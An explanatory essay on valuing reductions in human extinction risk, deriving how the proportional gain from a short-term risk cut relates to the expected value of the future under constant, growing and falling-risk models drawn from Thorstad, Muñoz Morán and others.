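# Measuring the Value of Reducing Extinction Risk Against the Expected Value of the Future

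## The two quantities and the dispute about them

If human beings die out, the value they and their descendants would have created is lost. Moral philosophers, and researchers who advise charities on priorities, have therefore tried to work out how much good an action does by making extinction slightly less likely. The calculation involves two quantities, the value of the whole future and the amount the action adds to it. The second is usually a tiny fraction of the first, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from that.

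Suppose an action adds one part in five million to the value of the future. That gain could be tiny or very large, depending on how much the future is worth. If the future is worth about 450 more years of the world as it is now, the gain is 47 minutes. If the future holds 100 trillion lives, the gain is 20 million lives. Even 47 minutes is more than it sounds, because eight billion people would live through it, for a total of about 700,000 years of life.

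### Expected value, baseline and gain

Nobody knows how the future will go, so both quantities are expected values. The expected value of an uncertain prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of going extinct this century, which would leave a future worth nothing, and an 80% chance of surviving into a future worth 10 units. The expected value of the future is then 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10, or 8 units. If someone's action lowers the chance of extinction to 19%, the expected value rises to 0.81 × 10, or 8.1 units.

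The 8 units are the baseline (B), the expected value of the future if nobody takes the action. The extra 0.1 is the gain (G), and the proportional gain (G/B) is 0.1 divided by 8, or 1.25%. If the surviving future were worth 10 billion units instead of 10, the gain would be 100 million units and the proportional gain would still be 1.25%. The gain is an average over possibilities. In 99 cases out of 100 the action does not affect whether humanity survives, and in the remaining case it prevents extinction.

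The example is artificial in having only two outcomes. Any probability removed from extinction must therefore go to the good future. When there are many possible futures in between, the value of reducing extinction risk depends heavily on which futures become more likely instead.

Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, defines the gain the same way and works through a fuller case. He assumes that the risk of extinction is 0.2229% a year for the next hundred years, or about 20% over the century, and then an arbitrarily chosen 0.01% a year until the universe ends after 10,000 years. Each year that humanity survives counts as one year of the present world. The baseline expected value is 5,116.5 years. An action that halves the risk for the first five years raises this to 5,145.2 years, a gain of 28.6 years,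 or 0.56% of the baseline.

His report also has a harsher case, in which the yearly risk never falls and the baseline is only about 448 years. Removing one ten-thousandth of the risk for a single year then adds 0.0001 years, roughly one part in 4.5 million of the baseline. The opening puzzle is a rounded version of this example.

All of these figures concern extinction, the death of every human being. Many writers in the debate instead discuss existential risk, a broader term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined to cover both the premature end of intelligent life originating on Earth and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be an existential catastrophe without extinction. Conversely, Grilo, in the forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, guesses that human extinction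 would very probably not be an existential catastrophe, because another intelligent species might evolve or advanced AI systems might be worthy successors. The simplest models treat every existential catastrophe as an extinction after which nothing of value happens.

### How large the future might be

The size of the future depends on how long humanity lasts and how many people are alive at a time, and both numbers grow if people settle other worlds. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, first assumes that nobody ever leaves Earth. Mammal species tend to last between one and ten million years, and the age of our species suggests that the yearly extinction risk from natural causes is below 1 in 87,000. Newberry uses the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of one million years for humanity's natural lifespan. The United Nations projects a population of about 11 billion for 2100.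 Eleven billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries makes at least 100 trillion lives, around a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived.

The million-year figure covers only natural risks. Newberry also collects estimates of total extinction risk over the next hundred years, including human-made risks, and most fall between 1% and 20%. He does not think these risks shorten humanity's expected lifespan. Early extinction would lose at most the million years, whereas a civilisation that learned to protect itself might last for hundreds of millions, so a fair chance of lasting that long outweighs a fair chance of early extinction. This reasoning works if high risk is temporary. If a 20% risk recurred every century indefinitely, humanity could expect to last only another 448 years, which is the figure in Muñoz Morán's harsher case.

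Space settlement makes the numbers far bigger. The Sun gives off about two billion times the energy that falls on the Earth, and Newberry estimates that this could support some 20 quintillion lives a century for an average of 2.5 billion years, or about 10^27 lives in all. Even a one-in-a-million chance of settlement on that scale adds 10^21 lives to the expected total, ten million times the Earth-bound figure. When he includes the rest of the galaxy, the reachable universe and the possibility of digital persons (people who run on computers and have no biological body), Newberry's estimate rises to about 10^30 lives, though he regards this number as much less secure than the 100 trillion. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by Greaves and Tarsney, gives a figure between these two, 10^16 future lives, as a typical lower-end estimate.

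### Two senses of "astronomical"

Writers use "astronomical" for numbers of this kind, but not always for the same quantity. Sometimes it describes the whole future. The entry *Astronomical waste* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources, proposes the term "astronomical stakes" for what extinction would destroy. Writers often call this "astronomical waste", although that phrase properly refers to the value lost by delaying technological progress. Even if the future is astronomical in this sense, the gain from any particular action may not be.

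In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad defines the *astronomical value thesis* as the claim that the best available options for reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. He told a reader, in a comment under his blog summary of the paper, that "astronomical" means only that the value is very large, which is a test of absolute size. The paper also describes a comparative claim, which Thorstad attributes to Bostrom and Ord among others, that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than work on poverty, global health or racial injustice. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) base their method in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* on such a comparison. They treat the good that antimalarial bednets do per unit of spending as roughly the most that money can achieve in the near future, and they ask whether spending on the far future can do much better.

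A gain can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose an action removes all of this century's extinction risk but does not affect the risk in later centuries. On the simplest of Thorstad's models, its gain is at most one more century of the world as it is, which Thorstad calls "nothing to sneeze at, but hardly astronomical". That description seems reasonable when the gain is compared with 10^30 lives. But a century of the present world contains about 800 billion years of life, far more than any bednet programme provides, so the action would easily be more cost-effective than bednets unless it were extremely expensive.

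The gain from lowering existential risk could also be enormous in absolute terms without standing out from the alternatives. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* replies to Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. It argues that many other interventions rival existential risk reduction in expected value, even for somebody who is already convinced that the far future matters most. Grilo similarly remarks that even if cutting near-term extinction risk were astronomically cost-effective, it would not follow that it was astronomically *more* cost-effective than work on global health and animal welfare.

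Some reductions in risk fail both tests. Thorstad considers an action that lowers this century's risk by one trillionth. On his simplest model, the action is worth one trillionth of the value of a century. For eight billion people, that is less than one year of one person's life. Lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

### What to make of a tiny share

Some participants hold that reducing risk for a short time has negligible value compared with the whole future. Grilo is the clearest example, even though he estimates the future's expected size at 1.4 × 10^52 lives. He claims that lowering the risk for a few decades obviously makes the very worst futures less likely, but need not make the astronomically good ones noticeably more likely. The probability may move mostly to futures that are only slightly better than early extinction.

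He offers an analogy with a single human life. One year of the present world amounts to about 80 million lifetimes. If the whole expected future were scaled down to one lifetime of a hundred years, that year would last about 10^-35 seconds. Removing the risk of death during such an instant would barely change anyone's life expectancy. The analogy is persuasive only if the instant holds very little risk. A person with a 20% chance of dying in the next second would raise their life expectancy by a quarter by removing that danger. Grilo recognises this and answers that people should start out very sceptical of any claim that so much of the risk falls within so short a time.

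*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2020) examines a related objection, that far-future effects may be nearly impossible to predict. If so, short-term considerations would mostly determine the expected value of what people can do now, despite the astronomical importance of the far future.

The opposing view is that a tiny share of something so large is still enormous. Greaves and Tarsney present the standard argument that, because extinction threatens everything that might follow, lowering the risk "by even a tiny amount" carries enormous expected value. With 10^16 future lives at stake, one part in five million is two billion lives, and one part in a trillion is still 10,000. Bostrom made this kind of multiplication famous with much bigger numbers. The arithmetic is correct, but it can mislead if the share comes from one set of assumptions about the future and the whole from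 another.

Thorstad and the researchers at Rethink Priorities argue that the share and the whole depend on each other, so it makes no sense to judge either alone. The future is vast only if the risk falls to a low level at some point, or if later years are worth much more than present ones. Those same conditions determine how much a short reduction in risk adds. Muñoz Morán calculates, for twenty scenarios, the gain from an action that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. If the risk and the value of a year both stay constant, the gain is about 0.0005 years. If the risk drops after a dangerous period and value grows with the cube of time, the gain is about 55,000 years, roughly a hundred million times as much.

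Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, which summarises the report, concludes that the value is vast only in certain scenarios, each of which requires many assumptions. Depending on how likely one finds those scenarios, astronomical value "might be off the table after all". This position is more guarded than Grilo's, because someone who finds the favourable scenarios likely enough can accept the reasoning and still conclude that the gain is huge.

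### What the two sides share

Most of this disagreement takes place within a single ethical framework. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead lists four ethical questions to which the case for reducing existential risk is highly sensitive. Beckstead's answers are that it matters that people exist in the future, that each further period of flourishing is not worth less than the one before, that people should not discount future benefits, and that they should maximise expected value even in one-off gambles with a low probability of success and very high stakes.

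The first two answers rest on total utilitarianism, the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of everybody who ever lives. On this view, an extra happy life makes the world better, and a trillion such lives add a trillion times as much value. Person-affecting views, on which an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody in particular, give much less weight to people whom extinction would prevent from ever existing. Gustafsson and Kosonen observe in *Prudential Longtermism* that the straightforward argument from the enormous number of possible future people does not work on such views. They try to reach a similar conclusion from the small chance that people alive today will have extremely long lives.

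The third answer, zero time discounting, means that a year of good life counts the same whenever somebody lives it. Even at a discount rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and an endless future of constant value would be worth only 100 years of the present. Zero discounting still accounts for the chance that the future never arrives, because the baseline is an expected value, which gives less weight to centuries that humanity may not live to see.

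Thorstad accepts these commitments deliberately, because he wants an argument that could persuade defenders of the astronomical value thesis. He uses standard expected utility theory, allows total utilitarianism, and doesn't appeal to pure time preference (caring less about benefits merely because they come later). The debate also usually assumes that the future would be good on balance. Greaves and Tarsney state this assumption openly and point to philosophers who deny that extinction would be bad. For someone who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness, the baseline is negative, and a longer future makes it worse.

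## How the gain from a short reduction is calculated

Under these assumptions, we can calculate the gain from the chance of extinction in each coming period and the value of each period if humanity survives it. An action that lowers the risk for a short time changes only the first few extinction probabilities, so its effect on the total value takes a simple form.

### A sum over periods

Muñoz Morán draws the future as a line of forks. In each period the world ends with probability r, and nothing after that has any value. With probability 1 − r humanity survives, the value of the period goes into the total, and the next period begins. A period therefore contributes its value multiplied by the chance that humanity survives every period up to and including that one. The baseline is the sum of these contributions:

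B = (1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

The subscripts number the periods, so both risk and value can differ from one period to the next.

In a simplified example, the future lasts three centuries, each worth one unit if humanity survives it and each carrying a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the first century, a 64% chance of surviving the first two and a 51.2% chance of surviving all three. The baseline expected value is therefore 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or 1.952 units.

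A century in which humanity goes extinct adds nothing to this sum, even if extinction happens in the last week. Muñoz Morán relaxes most of the assumptions he inherited from earlier models, but he still assumes that nothing after extinction has value, because dropping that assumption would mean changing the whole approach.

The gain can be expressed as a share of the future's expected value only if that value is finite. Muñoz Morán proves that it is finite, even in a universe that lasts for ever, if extinction risk tends towards some number above zero and value stays constant, grows as a power of time, or levels off at a cap. In the long run, the chance of survival then shrinks by a constant proportion each year while value grows by a smaller and smaller proportion, so very distant years contribute almost nothing. The proof fails if the risk decays to zero or if value grows exponentially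 without limit.

### The share that one period's reduction adds

Every term in the sum contains the factor (1 − r₁), because nobody reaches a later period without surviving the first. Taking that factor out leaves

B = (1 − r₁) × A, where A = v₁ + (1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

A is what the future is worth to a humanity that is certain to survive the first period. Now suppose that somebody removes a fraction f of the first period's risk and changes nothing else. The chance of surviving that period rises from 1 − r₁ to 1 − (1 − f)r₁, an increase of f × r₁. A stays as it was. The gain is therefore

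G = f × r₁ × A

and dividing by the baseline gives the proportional gain:

G/B = f × r₁/(1 − r₁)

Because A cancels, the share depends only on how large the first period's risk is and how much of it the action removes. The length of humanity's future, the number of people in it, and the danger in later periods do not affect the share.

In the toy future, halving the first century's risk raises the three contributions to 0.9, 0.72 and 0.576. Each is 12.5% larger than before, matching the formula (0.5 × 0.2/0.8). If the third century were worth a thousand units instead of one, the baseline would be 513.44 and the gain would be 64.18, which is far larger in absolute terms but still 12.5% of the baseline.

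This general rule can be derived in a few steps from the published models. The same expression appears in an appendix to Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, as a step in a proof for the case where value grows with the cube of time. Thorstad also works out the baseline and the gain separately for constant value, slower growth, and a risk that is high now and falls later. Dividing his gain by his baseline gives f × r/(1 − r) in each of these cases.

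The gain can be a large share of the baseline. Removing all of a 20% risk raises the baseline by a quarter, and removing all of a 50% risk doubles it. The share is tiny when the reduction removes only a small fraction of a small risk. In the case behind the 47-minute puzzle, the formula gives 0.0001 × 0.002229/0.997771, or about one part in 4.5 million. The share would be the same whether the future held 450 years or a trillion.

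The formula assumes that A stays the same, meaning that the worlds an action rescues have the same prospects, on average, as the worlds that would have survived anyway. The true gain would be smaller than the formula gives if the rescued worlds were unusually fragile and likely to collapse a decade later, and larger if the action also made later centuries safer or better. Grilo's doubts about where the probability goes are doubts about this assumption.

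### Reductions that last for several periods

Many actions would reduce risk for more than one period. Muñoz Morán gives the example of a law restricting the computing power available for AI, which he supposes a new government would overturn after five years. Let S be the chance that humanity survives the whole window in which the action works if the action isn't taken, and S′ the chance if it is. The baseline, which is the expected value without the action, is the value expected during the window plus S times the value of the future after the window if humanity survives it.

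The action multiplies everything after the window by S′/S. If it did the same to everything inside the window, the gain would be exactly

(S′/S − 1) × B

The reduction reaches its full effect only at the end of the window, however. In the first year people have benefited from only one year of lower risk, and in the second from only two. The expression is therefore an upper bound on the gain, as long as no year has negative value. For a window of one period, it is exact and reduces to the formula above.

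The bound is closer to the true gain when more of the future's value comes after the period of reduced risk. Muñoz Morán uses a deliberately alarming sequence of risks, which begins 50%, 50%, 20%, to illustrate a reduction. Halving each risk raises the chance of surviving the three periods from 20% to about 50.6%. If the universe ended straight afterwards and each period were worth one unit, the baseline expected value would be 0.95 and the true gain 0.87, far below the bound of 1.45. If a million safe periods of equal value followed, the bound would be almost exact.

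His 28.6-year example is much closer to the million-period case. In it, an action halves the yearly risk of 0.2229% for five years, which raises the chance of surviving those years from 98.89% to 99.44%. The resulting bound is 28.64 years, about four days more than the computed gain of 28.63 years.

A second calculation gives the same number. The action lowers the chance of extinction within five years from 1.11% to 0.56%, so it prevents extinction in that period in about one case in 180. If humanity survives the five years, it can expect a future worth about 5,169 more years, and one 180th of that is between 28 and 29 years.

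Almost all of the 28.6 years come after the period that the action protects. The five-year window contributes about six days, and the rest of the first century contributes roughly half a year. The other 28.1 years come after that, when the yearly risk in the example has dropped to 0.01%. The action makes humanity slightly more likely to reach those later years, but it does not make them safer.

When risks are small, adding up the probabilities that the action removes gives a quick approximation. Here the action removes half of 0.2229% five times, for a total of 0.557%, compared with a true share of 0.560%.

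### The Simple Model

Converting the share into an amount of value requires calculating the baseline. The easiest way is to assume that every century has the same value v and the same risk r. Thorstad calls this the Simple Model and credits it to Toby Ord. Ord's version circulated as unpublished notes, which *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler 2018) used as the starting point for a wider model. Later papers cite Sittler under the name Adamczewski.

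With constant risk and value, the baseline is a geometric series:

B = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If extinction risk is 50% per century, humanity can expect to survive one more century. At 1%, it can expect 99 more, and half of that expected time falls within the first 69 centuries. Thorstad gives figures of four centuries at 20% risk and almost a thousand at 0.1%.

Multiplying this baseline by the share gives the gain:

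G = v(1 − r)/r × f × r/(1 − r) = f × v

Both the risk and the length of the future have disappeared. An action that removes 10% of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, at every level of risk:

| Risk per century (r) | Baseline (B) | Share added by removing 10% of this century's risk (G/B) | Gain (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 2.5% | 0.1v |
| 2% | 49v | 0.2% | 0.1v |
| 0.2% | 499v | 0.02% | 0.1v |
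| 0.02% | 4,999v | 0.002% | 0.1v |

The action adds ten years of the present world in every row, because the gain's share of the baseline shrinks in proportion as the baseline grows. Either figure alone is misleading. Judged by its share, the action would seem more than a thousand times as good at a risk of 20% as at 0.02%. A reader who saw only the baselines might expect it to do more good at the lower risk, since much more is at stake. If the risk were one in a billion per century, the baseline would be about a billion centuries, the share one part in ten billion, and the gain still ten years.

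Even if the expected value of the future is vast, a tiny fraction of it can be an ordinary amount.

The cancellation is easiest to understand for an action that removes all of this century's risk. Humanity is then certain to survive the century, and its prospects at the end are the same as they were at the start, because every century is the same in this model. The action adds one safe century before an unchanged future, so its value is that of one century. Removing a tenth of the risk gives a tenth of that value.

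In *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Harris explains this without symbols. If the risk is high, humanity's future is probably short, so halving the risk this century cannot add much to it. If the risk is low, the future is long, but halving the risk lowers the probability of extinction only slightly. Ord, quoted by Sittler, comments that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes".

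Thorstad targets existential risk pessimism, his term for the view that the risk this century is very high, say 20%. On the Simple Model, pessimism gives no extra reason to put effort into reducing the risk, although people commonly think it does. If the risk this century is 20%, halving it is worth half a century, and if the risk is only 2%, halving it is worth half a century too.

Thorstad's cap of one century applies to actions that reduce risk for a century. An action that removes all risk for one year is worth at most one year. Muñoz Morán's results, which use years instead of centuries, agree with this. He finds that removing one ten-thousandth of a single year's risk is worth 0.0001 years, which is f × v with f = 0.0001 and v = one year.

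Some papers write the baseline as v/r instead of v(1 − r)/r, and Muñoz Morán's text uses both. The expression v/r is correct if each century's value arrives at the start of the century, whether or not humanity survives to the end. At a risk of 20%, the baseline is then 5v, and removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the expected value by 2% instead of 2.5%. The gain is 0.1v under either convention.

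### The model people use without noticing

Sittler, again following Ord, contrasts this with what he calls the trivial model, which people often use informally when they argue for reducing extinction risk. In this model, humanity either reaches its full potential, which has some immense value, or goes extinct first. The expected value of the future is that immense value multiplied by one minus the total risk of extinction. The two-outcome example that introduced the baseline and the gain is a trivial model.

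The arithmetic is correct, and the share formula holds for this model. Sittler objects that the inputs are nearly impossible to estimate. The risk in this model is the risk of *ever* failing, over however many centuries it takes to reach safety, and it is hard to say how much anybody could change that. The model also assigns no value to partial success, although a civilisation that lasts for a thousand centuries and then dies has surely achieved something. At worst, he says, people may mistakenly use this century's risk as the total.

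That mistake can greatly overstate the gain. Suppose that every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that somebody values humanity's full potential at a million times the value of the present century. If they treat this century's risk as the only obstacle, lowering it to 19% seems worth 10,000 centuries. On the Simple Model, the same reduction is worth a twentieth of a century, or five years. The larger figure would be right only if humanity were safe after this century. Some people believe something close to that, but they need to argue for it, because the multiplication is not evidence for it.

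### Percentage points and fractions of the risk

So far f has been a fraction of the existing risk, so it is the same for a cut from 20% to 10% as for a cut from 2% to 1%. One objection is that the first cut removes ten percentage points and the second only one, so the first may be much harder to achieve. It might be fairer to compare a cut from 20% to 19% with a cut from 2% to 1%.

Thorstad takes up this objection and calculates the value of an absolute reduction. If f now stands for the number of percentage points by which this century's risk falls (written as a probability, so that one point is 0.01), the Simple Model gives

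G = f × v/r

Reducing a 20% risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01/0.2, or 0.05 centuries, while the same reduction to a 2% risk is worth half a century, ten times as much. Switching to absolute reductions therefore makes things worse for the pessimist, because high risk now lowers the value of the action. Thorstad compares risks of 20% and 0.2%, where a given absolute reduction is a hundred times as valuable at the lower level.

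The two results are consistent. Removing one percentage point removes half of a 2% risk but only a twentieth of a 20% risk, so f × v again gives 0.5v and 0.05v. The value of the future to a humanity that is certain to survive this century is v/r, which is large only when the continuing risk is low. Each percentage point of risk removed adds one hundredth of that value.

Unlike the Simple Model, Sittler's version gives this century's risk its own symbol, separate from the risk in all later centuries. He finds that the value of removing a percentage point of this century's risk depends only on the later risk. High risk this century therefore makes removing a point less valuable only if the risk is assumed to stay high.

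The two measures are easy to confuse, and Sittler does so when he writes that halving a risk of 1% a century would add fifty centuries to humanity's expected duration. Halving that risk removes half a percentage point and adds half a century, which matches his next calculation. Adding fifty centuries would require removing 50 percentage points, which is impossible when the risk is only 1%.

A similar confusion came up in the comments on the forum version of Muñoz Morán's report, published by Rethink Priorities. In the report, Muñoz Morán describes a reduction of f = 0.0001 as "one basis point", a financial term for a hundredth of a percentage point. A commenter objected that f is a fraction of the risk, whereas a basis point is an absolute amount, and Muñoz Morán agreed to make the wording clearer. With constant value and a constant yearly risk of 0.2229%, removing one ten-thousandth of one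 year's risk is worth about 53 minutes, while removing an actual basis point, which is about 4.5% of that risk, is worth 16 days.

The better measure depends on what the action does and how its cost changes with the level of risk. Ord and Sittler favour measuring a reduction as a fraction of the existing risk, because they expect each further percentage point to be harder to remove when few are left. Muñoz Morán keeps the fractional assumption for the same reason. A fractional measure fits an action such as better disease surveillance, which might catch a certain proportion of dangerous outbreaks however many there are. An absolute measure fits an action that removes one hazard of known size, such as an asteroid on a possible collision course, which adds roughly the same number of percentage points whether humanity's other risks are large or small.

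The effort needed to reduce the risk matters for the same reason. If halving the risk takes the same effort at every level, the Simple Model gives the same return on that effort whether the risk is high or low. If each percentage point takes the same effort, the return is ten times as high at a risk of 2% as at 20%. A higher permanent risk makes the work more worthwhile only if the same effort removes a larger fraction of the risk when the risk is high. This may be true of some dangers at first, before anyone has tried the easiest precautions.

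Ord concluded that adding half a century to civilisation's expected duration may be very valuable, but that the benefit is in keeping with the difficulty of achieving it. Halving the risk this century might require people to give up new technologies or live with much stricter security and surveillance.

### Why the plotted curves nearly coincide

The forum version of the report includes a grid of twenty small plots, one for each combination of four patterns of risk and five paths of value. Each plot has time on the horizontal axis, in most cases up to the year 140,000, and the expected value that humanity accumulates up to each year on the vertical axis. A solid blue curve shows the baseline, and dotted curves show the total after an action that halves the risk for various lengths of time. Muñoz Morán chose such a drastic reduction "for entirely pedagogical reasons". The gain from an action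 is the height of its dotted curve minus the height of the solid one.

For a short reduction, the gap between the curves is almost too small to see. Once the action has ended, every year adds S′/S times as much to the dotted curve as to the solid one, so by the right-hand edge the dotted curve is higher by the proportional gain, which is 0.56% in the five-year example. In a panel ten centimetres tall, that is a little over half a millimetre. For the reduction of one ten-thousandth that Muñoz Morán considers more realistic, five years of lower risk would produce a gap of about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. Only the curves for much longer reductions can separate clearly from the baseline.

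In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the same quantities as areas on a graph. He plots the value of humanity at each moment, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the area between the old and new curves is the value of changing it. If the height at each moment also includes the chance of survival, the five-year action in the worked example raises the whole later curve by 0.56%. In the year 1,000, this adds about a day and a half of present value. The strip between the curves is thin, but it runs for thousands of years, and its total area is 28.6 years.

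A small share looks small in both pictures because each shows the entire future. The scale of the vertical axis also changes from panel to panel in Muñoz Morán's grid, which removes the only visual clue to the size of the gain. The axis is in thousands of present years in the panel with constant risk and steadily growing value, and in billions in one of the panels with two separate periods of danger. If the first five years carry the same risk in both panels, halving that risk produces the same 0.56% gap in both.

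Changing the assumptions about the far future does not widen the percentage gap either. The baseline curves in most panels flatten out because the default settings leave a permanent risk of 0.01% a year. One forum commenter pointed out that this gives a civilisation that has survived its dangerous period a chance of about 10^-43 of lasting another million years, which he thought amounted to ruling out long-lived civilisations. With a lower permanent risk, the solid curve would climb much higher and for much longer, and the dotted curve would still finish 0.56% above it. The absolute gap would grow, however, from 5.6 years when the solid curve is at a thousand years to 5.6 million years when it is at a billion.

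## When a small share of the future is a large amount

On the Simple Model, a long future never comes with a large share, because the constant risk r determines both. The gain can be large only if the value of later centuries rises while this century's risk stays the same. Later centuries might be worth more than the present one, or they might be safer, and either would enlarge the baseline without changing the share, f × r/(1 − r).

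### Value that grows

A future century could be worth more than ours because more people are alive in it, or because they live longer or better. *High risk, low reward* considers linear growth, in which the Nth century is worth N times as much as the present one, and quadratic growth, in which it is worth N² times as much. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk then gives

Linear growth: G = f × v/r

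Quadratic growth: G = f × v(2 − r)/r²

With constant value, the gain was f × v. The extra factors of r in the denominators come from the length of the future. At a constant risk r, humanity can expect to last roughly 1/r centuries. If value grows linearly, those centuries are worth about 1/r times the present one on average, so the future is worth v/r² if humanity is sure to survive this century. The action reduces the probability of losing that future by f × r. Multiplying the two cancels one factor of r, as it did on the Simple Model, and leaves a gain of f × v/r. Quadratic growth leaves two factors of r in the denominator, and cubic growth, which Thorstad treats in an appendix, leaves three.

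His figures for an action that removes 10% of this century's risk are as follows, with the share and the constant-value case added for comparison:

| Risk per century (r) | Share (G/B) | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v | 60.5v |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v | 73,505v |
| 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v | 75 million v |
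| 0.02% | 0.002% | 0.1v | 500v | 5 million v | 75 billion v |

Along each row, the gain rises but remains the same share of the baseline. At a risk of 20%, faster growth raises the baseline from 4v to 20v, 180v and 2,420v, and the gain is always 2.5% of that. Down each growth column, the gain rises as the risk falls, even though its share of the baseline shrinks. Thorstad therefore thinks that growth makes matters worse for the pessimist. Raising the risk from 0.2% to 20% divides the gain by 100 under linear growth and by about 11,000 under quadratic growth. At 20%, the action is worth less than five centuries of the present world even under quadratic growth.

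Cubic growth has a physical motivation. Tarsney considers a civilisation that settles every habitable planet within a sphere expanding at a fixed speed, and the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. Thorstad doubts that this growth would continue indefinitely. Demographic models project that the human population will shrink, and a spacefaring people would have to be remarkably committed to expansion to keep settling in every direction for centuries. The starting date also matters, because if risk stays at 20% a century and the expansion begins in two thousand years, humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving to begin it.

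If value multiplies by a fixed factor each century, the baseline is finite only when that factor is smaller than 1/(1 − r). At a risk of 20% a century, the limit is growth of 25% a century, or about 0.22% a year. Growth at or above that rate for ever would make the baseline infinite, and a share of it would be meaningless. It is implausible that growth would continue for ever. Thorstad calculates that if income per person grew by 2.1% a year from today's $12,000, it would exceed $10^100 within 110 centuries. He adds that growth in income need not bring equal growth in well-being, since Elon Musk is more than a million times richer than Thorstad but presumably not a million times better off.

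Growth that is fast at first and then stops is harder to dismiss. In the computer notebook that accompanies his report, Muñoz Morán (2023) models a "logistic" path, in which value grows by about 3% a year at first and levels off at a million times its present level. He combines this path with a constant risk of 20% a century. His results imply that the future's expected value equals that of around 160 million years of the present world. Lowering this century's risk from 20% to 18% would add 2.5%, or about 4 million years.

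So a pessimist can get a very large gain from growth alone, provided that most of the growth happens within about five centuries, while humanity still has a fair chance of being alive. But a million times the present value would mean about eight quadrillion people living as well as people do now, or fewer people with much better lives. Newberry's estimate of what the Sun's energy could support allows for that many people, but growing that much within five centuries is a very demanding assumption.

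### Risk that falls

The other way to enlarge the baseline is to make later centuries safer. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations tend to acquire the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it, and that some get through this "time of perils" while others perish. In Thorstad's model of the idea, the risk is r in each of the first N centuries and a much lower rₗ in every century after that. Value is constant. Let V be the value of a future that carries only the lower risk, so that V = v(1 − rₗ)/rₗ. The baseline is

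B = [1 − (1 − r)^N] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × V

and an action that removes a fraction f of the first century's risk has a gain of

G = f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V

The first part of the gain is the value the action adds during the dangerous period. It is at most f × v, the gain on the Simple Model. The second part is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. The action adds to this second part only if it saves humanity in the first century and humanity then survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries without its help.

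Suppose that the danger lasts for two centuries at 20% each and that the risk then falls to 0.1% a century. A safe future is worth 999 centuries. Removing a tenth of the first century's risk prevents extinction in 2% of cases, and humanity goes on to survive the second century in 80% of those. The action therefore adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 999 centuries, which comes to about 16 centuries. Thorstad gives the gain for other lengths of the dangerous period and other levels of later risk, always with a 20% risk at first and a 10% reduction:

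| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(His text describes the 16-century case as worth 160 centuries, but his formula and his table both give 16. The larger figure belongs to a later risk of 0.01%.)

The action adds 2.5% to the value of the future in every cell. The gain is 16v on a baseline of 641v, 160v on a baseline of 6,401v, and 0.1v on a baseline of about 4v, the case where the risk never fell. Someone who knew only the percentage could not tell which of these worlds they were in, although the largest gain is 1,600 times the smallest.

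Fifty dangerous centuries are about as bad as an endless series of them, because humanity is very unlikely to survive all fifty. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and good reason to spend heavily on precautions. The second has almost no chance of surviving the year, whatever they do today, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

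In this model, pessimism about the whole long run lowers the value of reducing risk, but pessimism about only the near future can raise it. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1% a century, removing a tenth of the first century's risk is worth 16v if the danger is 20% a century, but only about 2v if it is 2%. The second part of the gain depends on r × (1 − r)^(N−1), which is greatest when r equals 1/N. A higher risk therefore makes a proportional reduction more valuable up to 50% a century for a danger lasting two centuries, and up to 10% for one lasting ten.

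The large figures hold only if the later risk is extremely low. A later risk of 0.1% a century is close to Newberry's upper limit on natural extinction risk, which is about 0.11%. Ord estimates natural risk at one in ten thousand a century, the 0.01% in the bottom row. If he is right, a total risk of 0.01% would require human-caused risk to be zero in every later century.

### Growth and safety together

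Muñoz Morán's calculations combine both changes. The default settings in his notebook confirm that his time of perils has the same risks as his 28.6-year example, which are 20% over the first century and about 1% per century afterwards. The action removes one ten-thousandth of the first year's risk and none of the later risk, so its value is again one part in 4.5 million of the baseline, or 2.2 parts in ten million, whatever happens after that year.

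The gains in his report, in years of the present world, are:

| Risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0001 | 0.00055 | 0.0050 | 0.067 | 36 |
| Time of perils | 0.00177 | 0.18 | 36 | 10,900 | 1,720 |
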